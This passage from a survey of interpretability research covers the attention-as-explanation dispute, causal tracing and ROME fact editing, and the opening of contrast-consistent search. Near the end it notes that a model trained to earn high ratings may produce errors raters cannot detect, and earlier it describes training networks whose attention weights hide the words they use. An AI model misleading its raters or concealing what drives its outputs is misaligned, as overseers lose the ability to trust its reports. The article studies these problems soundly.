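In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues used the weights more modestly, as a sign of which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. They drew the weights for four sentences, three of them randomly selected, as grids with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, but not where French reverses the word order. When "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the bright cells ran from "Area" back to "European".

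That phrase already makes the later claim. The same paper also gives the reason to doubt it, because it describes each $h_j$ as holding information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position $j$. A weight on $h_j$ is therefore a weight on a summary centred on one word, but the picture labels it with only that word.

In December 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace later quoted these words as a summary of the common view, but left out the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim to tasks that involve an alignment between input and output, such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace did not test those tasks, so their results do not contradict the full sentence.

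The broader claim did exist, however. Jain and Wallace cite several papers that offered attention as a source of interpretability, including a 2016 paper by Choi and colleagues on a model for health records. They acknowledge that Wallace co-wrote one that year. Their experiments came 53 months after the alignment pictures of 2014 and 26 months after the explicit statement of 2016.

In June 2017, Koehn and Knowles compared attention weights with the output of fast-align, a conventional program that matches words between a text and its translation, in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. For five language pairs, the largest weight fell on the word fast-align had chosen 72.5% to 78.0% of the time, but for German to English the figure was 14.9%. In one German sentence all the weights seemed to be off by one position, yet the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no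 intuitive explanation. Their comparison shows that the weights can look wrong to a person who knows both languages. It does not establish whether the weights misrepresent the network, which may have used the neighbouring position.

### The experiments of February 2019

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are a faithful explanation, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output. They tested both predictions on seven two-way classification tasks, question answering, and SNLI, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the classification tasks were about the sentiment of film reviews, from the SST and IMDB datasets. The other five classification tasks used tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (from the 20 Newsgroups collection),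 news stories, and hospital discharge summaries of patients who might have diabetes or had one of two kinds of anaemia.

Their main network had a bidirectional LSTM between the words and the attention layer. This recurrent layer processes the text in both directions, so every word can affect the activation at every position. For comparison, they trained a simpler network that processes each word on its own before attention averages the results.

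For each text they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With the recurrent network, the average was about 0.4 on SST and about 0.1 on the hockey and baseball posts. With the simpler network, it was 0.65 or more on all seven classification tasks. They also ranked words by how much the output changed when each one was deleted. This ranking agreed with attention to a similar degree, with an average $\tau$ of about 0.34 on SST for the recurrent network. On every task but SNLI, the deletion ranking agreed better with the gradient ranking than with the attention ranking.

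Jain and Wallace note that most words in a long text hardly matter, yet $\tau$ counts disagreements about their order as fully as disagreements about the few most important words. They argue that this noise should have lowered the figures for the simpler network as well. That seems a fair answer to the objection that the low values are only noise, though agreement on the most important words might still be good.

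The other experiments changed the weights while keeping the activations $h_j$ fixed. The researchers shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output, which was often tiny even when one word had a large weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the output almost unchanged. In its simplest form the search is

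$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. Its limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both. Exchanging the weights of "a" and "dull" gives 0.25. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum.

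In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". The search moved them to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. A reader shown the new heat map would reach a different conclusion about why the network rated the review as negative. The main exception was the diabetes task. When a summary pointed to diabetes, changing the weights changed the output considerably, probably because the evidence was in a few unmistakable words.

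The paper's claims are more qualified than its title. Jain and Wallace restrict their doubts to recurrent networks and deny that gradients are ground truth. They accept that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer, and that one output may have several plausible explanations.

### Erasing weights

Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith had been working on the question independently. In June, their paper *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, the activations $h_j$, and not whether they identify the important words. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In the three-word example, setting the weight on "dull" to zero would leave "a" with 0.27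 and "film" with 0.73.

They used product and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten possible labels. One of their networks applies attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested this second stage. For about 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision and erasing a random sentence did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the largest weight does give some indication of which sentence affects the decision. But for 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, even though a text usually had ten sentences or fewer.

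They next erased inputs one at a time, from the largest attention weight down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every network with a layer that mixed words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In ten of 16 such networks, it needed fewer on more than half of all test texts.

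The most informative comparison was between kinds of network. With recurrent layers, a decision often stayed the same after a very large share of the inputs was removed. It changed much sooner when the earlier layer mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with the good correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their simpler network, and with the two versions of the "dull" example. Serrano and Smith also connect the result to the translation weights that were off by one position, since a recurrent layer can move information from one position to the next. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

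### The reply of August 2019

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter had first set out their objections in a blog post. After the online discussion that followed, Jain and Wallace posted a revised version of their paper, in which they thank both critics for their comments. Wiegreffe and Pinter respond to this version in their own paper. They find the correlation experiments convincing and focus their criticism on the adversarial weights.

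They first object that the network computes attention weights from its activations, using parameters learned together with all the others, so the weights are not a separate part of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce those weights. Their search was also loosely constrained. An average IMDB review has 179 words, each with its own weight, but the output is one number, so many sets of weights would be expected to lead to the same result.

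The other objection is that an output can have more than one explanation. People offer attention as one explanation, and finding another does not make it false.

The objection about the missing connection counts strongly against treating the adversarial heat map as an equally good explanation of the same network, but less against the shuffling experiment, which used the network's own activations. If the output barely changes when the weights are shuffled, the particular weights did little to determine it. In the first of four experiments on recurrent networks, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights mattered at all.

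They trained networks whose attention weights were fixed and equal. If these did as well as ordinary networks, there would be no point in interpreting the weights. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Equal weights lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news stories, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The posts had given the worst correlations in the original paper, so dropping them removed some of its most striking evidence. But equal weights lowered the score most on the diabetes task, where the correlation was still below 0.5.

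Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting points. The weights were quite stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they differed a great deal from one training run to the next. This makes the very different adversarial weights on those texts less remarkable. But it also means a doctor would be unwise to read much into a heat map, since retraining the same network can produce a different one for the same patient.

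The diagnostic experiment asked whether the weights contain useful information about words. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a network that sees each word on its own, with no context, and gave it a fixed weight for every word. They took these weights from several places and compared the resulting F1 scores:

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
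| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network performed better with attention weights taken from the recurrent network than with weights it had learned itself. The recurrent network's weights must therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, which is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the word-by-word network's success with these weights does not show that the recurrent network relied on the same words.

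The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth experiment, which was meant to repair the search for alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to give the same outputs as the original with different attention, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart at the expense of matching the outputs. One network now had to produce all the alternative weights for a dataset, by the usual computation.

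A trained adversary could often move the attention weights far from the original ones while keeping similar outputs. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615, not far below the maximum, and its F1 score of 0.905 was no worse than the original's. On the diabetes task, moving the weights about as far lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. For the same closeness to the original outputs, the trained adversaries could not move the weights as far as the text-by-text search had, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. They still confirm its main point for some tasks, and think it should worry anyone who expects attention to give "one true, faithful interpretation". The adversaries' weights also guided the word-by-word network poorly, except on the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the dataset, which has mostly positive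 examples and a few telltale words, and on which the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones.

### What counts as an explanation

By the autumn of 2019 the two sides disagreed less about results than about the meaning of "explanation", the word in both titles. For Jain and Wallace, it meant how far each word was responsible for the output. Under that meaning, two very different heat maps for the same output are a serious problem. If the output stays the same whether the weight falls on "waste" or on "was", the weights cannot be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to demand a single explanation under this meaning.

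Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers have used the word "explanation" differently. Rudin defined explainability in 2018 as a plausible reconstruction of how a decision was made, which need not be faithful, and Riedl compared it in 2019 to the stories people tell to justify their past actions. Several such accounts can be acceptable at once, so the adversarial experiments don't rule out attention as an explanation in this sense. Testing these accounts requires asking people, which neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter did. This definition also has a serious drawback, because it allows a convincing explanation that may be false, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg feared in their example of the judge and the defendant.

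Attention weights are also an explanation in a narrower sense that nobody in the dispute denies, because they give the exact proportions in which the network mixed its activations. Problems arise when someone applies these proportions to the corresponding input words, and they grow the more the activations have already been mixed.

Under a stricter, causal meaning of "explanation", attention weights do not qualify at all. According to Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while everything else stays the same, and that this is impossible with attention. The erasure example shows part of the difficulty, since removing the weight of "dull" forces the other two up. This requirement may be too demanding, because an experiment can still be informative when it changes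 more than one quantity.

Bastings and Filippova propose to settle the dispute by asking who needs the explanation and what for. They found that most of the papers implicitly assume a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most. For that purpose they see no good reason to use attention, because saliency methods follow the whole path from the words to the output, while attention weights describe one point along it. They find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients as the explanation. Convenience is not much of a reason to use attention either, since computing the gradients takes one line of code. But they concede that some saliency methods are unreliable too, and endorse none in particular. They also accept that attention may suit other users and purposes, citing work by Strout and colleagues in which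 attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

### Later evidence, and the case of transformers

In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues made the case against trusting attention more practical by proposing a training method. As Bastings and Filippova describe it, the method lowers the attention weights on a chosen set of "impermissible" words while the network demonstrably still uses them. The network computes these misleading weights itself, which answers the objection that adversarial weights do not belong to any real network. Someone who looked only at the heat map would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the impermissible words. This does not mean that ordinary training produces such networks.

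The part of the original paper that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted was later challenged. Chaszczewicz reports that Neely and colleagues rejected agreement between methods as a test in 2021. A low correlation with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are nearly right, and Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of methods. The low values of $\tau$ are therefore still valid as measurements, but they don't show which of the two rankings is wrong. This criticism applies less to the erasure experiments because they measure changes in the network's own decisions.

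Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) gave attention some new support in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, which used most of the datasets of the 2019 paper. They collected the activations with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second largest, and so on, and estimated how much information each group held about the output. With a bidirectional LSTM and the kind of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced, groups with larger weights tended to hold more. When the weights were nearly equal, their order did not indicate which groups held more. Because the method compares groups drawn from many texts, it supports a general tendency more than it supports using attention to explain any single output. As with a probe, the network may not use the information that the method finds.

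Several researchers questioned the choice of task. Vashishth and colleagues objected in 2019 that attention matters much less in classifying one text than in tasks with two, such as translation. Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights badly damage a translation network, while random ones hardly affect a text classifier. But the evidence on tasks with two texts is mixed. In the 2019 experiments, shuffling the weights disturbed the answers to questions about CNN news stories, but on SNLI the attention weights correlated with gradients no better than they did for film reviews. Ding and colleagues found in 2019 that even for translation, where the practice began, saliency methods gave better word alignments than attention.

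None of these results carries over directly to transformers, the architecture of current language models. The classifiers in the dispute had a single attention layer close to the output, or two at most, and so gave one weight per word or sentence. A transformer has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, called heads, that work in parallel. With 12 layers of 12 heads it computes 144 grids of weights for one text, and anyone who wants a single heat map must decide how to combine them. The formula for the scores is usually different as well. Serrano and Smith name multiple heads, that other formula and self-attention, in which the positions of a text attend to one another, as cases they had not tested and that might behave differently. (In the 2022 experiments, the formula that transformers use did worse than the older one, though still in small networks with a single attention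 layer.)

Transformers also mix information between words, which is what made the heat maps misleading in the networks of 2019. In those networks, a recurrent layer did the mixing before attention was applied. In a transformer, each attention layer does it before the next, so by the upper layers the activation above "dull" may depend substantially on the rest of the sentence. Raw attention weights in those layers are therefore probably no better a guide to the important words than they were in the 2019 networks, but this is an inference from the architecture, and the 2019 experiments cannot establish it.

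Bastings and Filippova defend studying attention in transformers another way, by looking at what individual heads do. Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 and identified a few distinct functions. Their claims are about a mechanism and do not depend on reading the weights as reasons for an output. In 2023 Chaszczewicz found that people still used attention as an explanation in many tasks, and she cited a 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues for the view that the debate over when it is a good one was continuing.

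## Causal tracing of stored facts and its failure to predict where edits work, 2022 to 2026

Causal tracing assigns importance to places inside a network, whereas saliency maps and attention weights assign it to parts of the input. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, February 2022) introduced the method to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Meng and colleagues then changed facts by rewriting weights near the places they had found, and took the success of these edits as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Eleven months later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported that tracing a fact gives almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

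### Three runs of one sentence

Each layer of a transformer has an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to the activation at each position, which the next layer receives. Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

Suppose the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and should continue with "Seattle". It splits the text into tokens, and the last token of the subject is "le". In the clean run, the model reads the sentence as it stands, and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about. In the third run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation,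 at token $i$ and layer $l$, and let the model compute everything that follows. The indirect effect of that activation is the rise in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{restored}(i,l)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten noise samples per fact, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the most effective single activation at the last subject token raised it to 19.5%, an indirect effect of about 11 of the 18.5 percentage points lost.

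Effects were large at the end of the sentence and at the last token of the subject, where the average effect peaked around layer 15. The first was expected, because the model's answer comes directly from the last activation at the end of the sentence. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", cannot depend on the later words "is in downtown". If restoring this activation brings back "Seattle", it must carry something specific to the Space Needle that later layers can use to predict the city.

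To separate the MLPs from attention, Meng and colleagues restored the output of each part alone. Restoring a single layer usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring MLP outputs had the largest effect at the last subject token, in the ten layers centred on layer 17, where it raised the average probability to 15.0%. Restoring attention outputs had the largest effect at the last word before the answer, in the layers centred on layer 32. From this they inferred that MLPs in the middle of the model recall facts as it processes the end of a name. For "Windows Media Player", however, the decisive token was "Windows", and for some facts that the model was unsure of, no group of MLPs within the subject stood out. Larger models of 6 and 20 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with peaks at different layers.

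### Rewriting one matrix

A trace shows that an activation matters, but not that nearby weights store the fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP. They treated the matrix as a memory that returns a value $v = Wk$ when it receives a key $k$. One of their edits was the false statement "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The key $k_*$ is the MLP's inner activation at the end of Curie's name, averaged over several texts. The value $v_*$ is an output, which they find by optimization, that makes the model answer "medicine". The new matrix has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturb the other pairs in the memory, $K$ and $V$, as little as possible:

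$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution adds to $W$ the product of one column and one row, which is a matrix of rank one:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. For any key $k$ with $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0$, the added term is zero and the MLP's output does not change.

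They scored the edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score is the share of related subjects that keep their true answers. In 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0%, 96.4% and 75.4% on these measures. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 78.1%, so ROME's edits had little effect on related subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100.0% on efficacy, but its neighbourhood score was 40.4%. A method that edits individual "knowledge neurons" had an efficacy of 28.7%. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

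Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the peaks that tracing had found. They concluded that they had "an accurate understanding not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts, and such averages can match even if tracing a particular fact does not predict where that fact is easiest to change.

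### The test of January 2023

Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether causal tracing predicts where edits work. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly. They traced each fact with a window of five layers, then edited it at eight layers ranging from the first to the last. Their main score was the rise in the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

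If causal tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easiest to change near the layer where its trace peaks. Hase and colleagues fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer and the tracing effect each explained. With ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% (a correlation of about 0.13 in magnitude), and both together explained 94.8%. The best layers for editing were much the same for every fact, regardless of where its trace peaked.

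Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit, since it need not change the place where the true fact is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems that resembled tracing more closely. They also used three more methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. The problems and results for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" were as follows.

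| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer alone, across four methods | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7% to 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when noise hides the subject | 6.7% to 75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64.3% to 92.5% | 0.3 points |
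| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3% to 90.5% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject | 34.5% to 69.7% | 3.2 points |

When the layer explains 94.7% of the variation, little remains for tracing to explain, but tracing also added little in two rows where the layer explained far less. In tracing reversal with one-layer fine-tuning, the layer explained only 6.7% and tracing added nothing. For ROME's success on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and which Hase and colleagues consider of little practical significance.

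The result also held for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. These were tested separately because a fact spread over the whole model would be partly present in any layer one edited. The result was the same for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. All the experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

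### Which claim fell

The refuted claim was that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit to change it. Counting from February 2022, the refutation took 11 months. The current text of the paper that made the claim cites work from October 2022, so some of its wording may have been only about three months old by then. Hase and colleagues used the original team's dataset and editing method, and they thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods.

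Successful edits were also no longer evidence that tracing had found where a fact is stored. If an edit works even at a layer where tracing finds little effect, its success at a layer where tracing finds a large effect does not support the claim that the model stores the fact there. ROME's scores are unaffected, because the method does change the model's answers, whatever the reason.

Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where a model's activations carry factual information, but they separate this from the question of where to intervene to change the model's output. They credit tracing with showing the role of the last subject token, which is also where ROME works best on average. Their paper therefore refutes tracing as a guide to editing, at least for the models it tested, but only qualifies the claim about storage.

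### The effect of the noise

In September 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) questioned the part that Hase and colleagues had left intact by examining the choices behind a trace. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Causal tracing is the version that corrupts the subject with noise, and the usual alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one. For example, to find out what makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", researchers would use "The Colosseum is in" for the corrupted run, which is an ordinary sentence with the answer "Rome".

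Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the subject with noise and replacing it with another subject, using 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at once gave a clear peak near layer 16, much as in the original paper. With a replaced subject, the peak was no longer prominent. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Meng and colleagues had tried noise from other distributions and obtained similar traces, but they had not tried replacing the subject.

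Restoring a window of adjacent MLP layers together also enlarges the peak. Zhang and Nanda restored layers one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the same layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the peak of these sums, depending on the window. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak. One possible reason is that several layers do together what none of them can do alone, in which case the effect belongs to the group and cannot be assigned to the middle layer.

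The importance of the last subject token also depended partly on the measure. With noise added to the subject, this token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by the probability of "Paris", but only 0.77 times when measured by the difference between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome". With a replaced subject, the last token had the larger effect on both measures.

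Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement to noise because noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Their evidence that this disturbs the model comes from a different task, in the smallest GPT-2 model. A few attention heads help the model complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by copying the name "Mary". These heads normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas swapping the names leaves the mechanism intact. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the traces made with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peaks.

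### How an edit can work where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues had offered a hypothesis of their own for their result. A transformer builds up information gradually over its layers, so a strong enough edit at one layer may override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a specific mechanism. They studied patching along a single direction in the activations, which is a finer intervention than replacing a whole activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

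$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

In a hypothetical MLP, the inner activation has two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 for both, so the MLP contributes nothing to telling the two buildings apart. Patching from the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces the Colosseum's projection, $-1/\sqrt{2}$, with the Eiffel Tower's, $1/\sqrt{2}$. This adds $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$ and gives $(0, 1)$. The second number is now 1, which moves the model towards "Paris".

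The patch combines a difference that has no effect on the output with a pathway that is normally dormant, so it would be a mistake to conclude that this direction represents the building's location. We can see this by replacing the whole activation, which gives $(1, 0)$ and does not change the output.

Real MLPs have enough unread dimensions for such combinations. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP reduces 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in an MLP removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Without the direction's unread component, patching removed only 13.5%, and replacing the whole activation increased the preference by 8%. They also found such a direction after giving the MLP random weights, a result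 that recalls the randomization tests of saliency maps. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the model's answer to a factual prompt, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread component or replaced the whole activation.

ROME comes in because a rank-one edit is nearly the same operation. If the edit changes $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, it adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the MLP's output for every inner activation $x$. An intervention along a direction $v$, which need no longer have length 1, can add $-(v^\top x)\,Wv$. The two are closest for

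$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term makes the change point the right way. The second lies in the unread dimensions, and adjusting it matches how strongly each $x$ triggers the change. Makelov and colleagues found that this approximates ROME well over a wide range of middle layers. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in an MLP that has no part in recalling the fact, which would explain why edits worked wherever Hase and colleagues tried them.

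This shows that such pathways are available, but not that every successful edit uses one. An MLP might also hold two real representations that normally cancel out, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider that unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. They also do not reject patching along directions in general. When they searched the combined activation after the layer, instead of the MLP's inner activation, they found a direction whose effect hardly changed when they removed the part that the name-copying heads do not read.

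### How much an edit proves

An edit might still be good evidence of localization if it were the best possible edit at its location, not just the first that worked. Wang and Veitch explored this idea in a 2024 workshop paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* To find the optimal edit at a given location, they adapted techniques normally used to align language models with human preferences. They then gave an example in which the editing evidence looks strong but the localization is clearly wrong. One example cannot establish how common this is, but it is enough to show that a successful edit does not prove localization.

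Researchers have also questioned what counts as a successful edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux also confidently completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Such an edit would pass an efficacy test, but the model seems to have learned to produce "English" after her name, whatever the sentence asserts. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence about where, or even whether, the model has stored a new belief.

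Guo and colleagues nevertheless presented evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localization can help to change a model's knowledge when it identifies the components that look up a fact, rather than components chosen mainly by their effect on the output. It is less clear whether such results hold generally for unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the effectiveness of localized methods was still uncertain because nobody had evaluated them thoroughly enough.

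### Tracing in 2026

Researchers continued to use causal tracing after 2023, often to choose which layers to edit, the use that Hase and colleagues had tested. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing system that traces six models and edits the consecutive layers with the largest total effect, which in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B are layers 2 to 8. This may well select reasonable layers, because choosing one set of layers for a whole model requires only that tracing effects and edit success agree on average. In March, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) extended tracing to models that process sound, and still described it as identifying where a model stores information. Other papers edit without tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), on editing moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer of a popular software toolkit.

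Newer measurements suggest that tracing effects and editing success agree only in some models, even when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. LLaDA's high correlation does not contradict the 2023 result, because it compares layers rather than individual facts. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in Dream, so a fault in tracing alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

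*KnowledgeDebugger* (July 2026) describes a tool that its developers used to trace the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris through three sentences. The peak came at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three sentences about one building are weak evidence, and the peaks did tend to fall in the same region of the model. But ROME changes a single layer, and the peaks differ too much to show which layer to edit for this fact.

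## Contrast-consistent search for what a model knows, 2022 to 2026

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels or the model's own answers. The paper was concerned with questions that people may be unable to answer. A model that learns to imitate people repeats their mistakes, and one that learns to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues hoped that the model's activations would still reflect which statements are true. A year later, other researchers proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective as well as truth does, and showed cases in which CCS found something other than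 truth.

### A probe without labels

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, which learns from examples labelled true or false, CCS relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ at the last token.

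The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so a probe might simply learn to recognize the word "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation, $\mu^+$, from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

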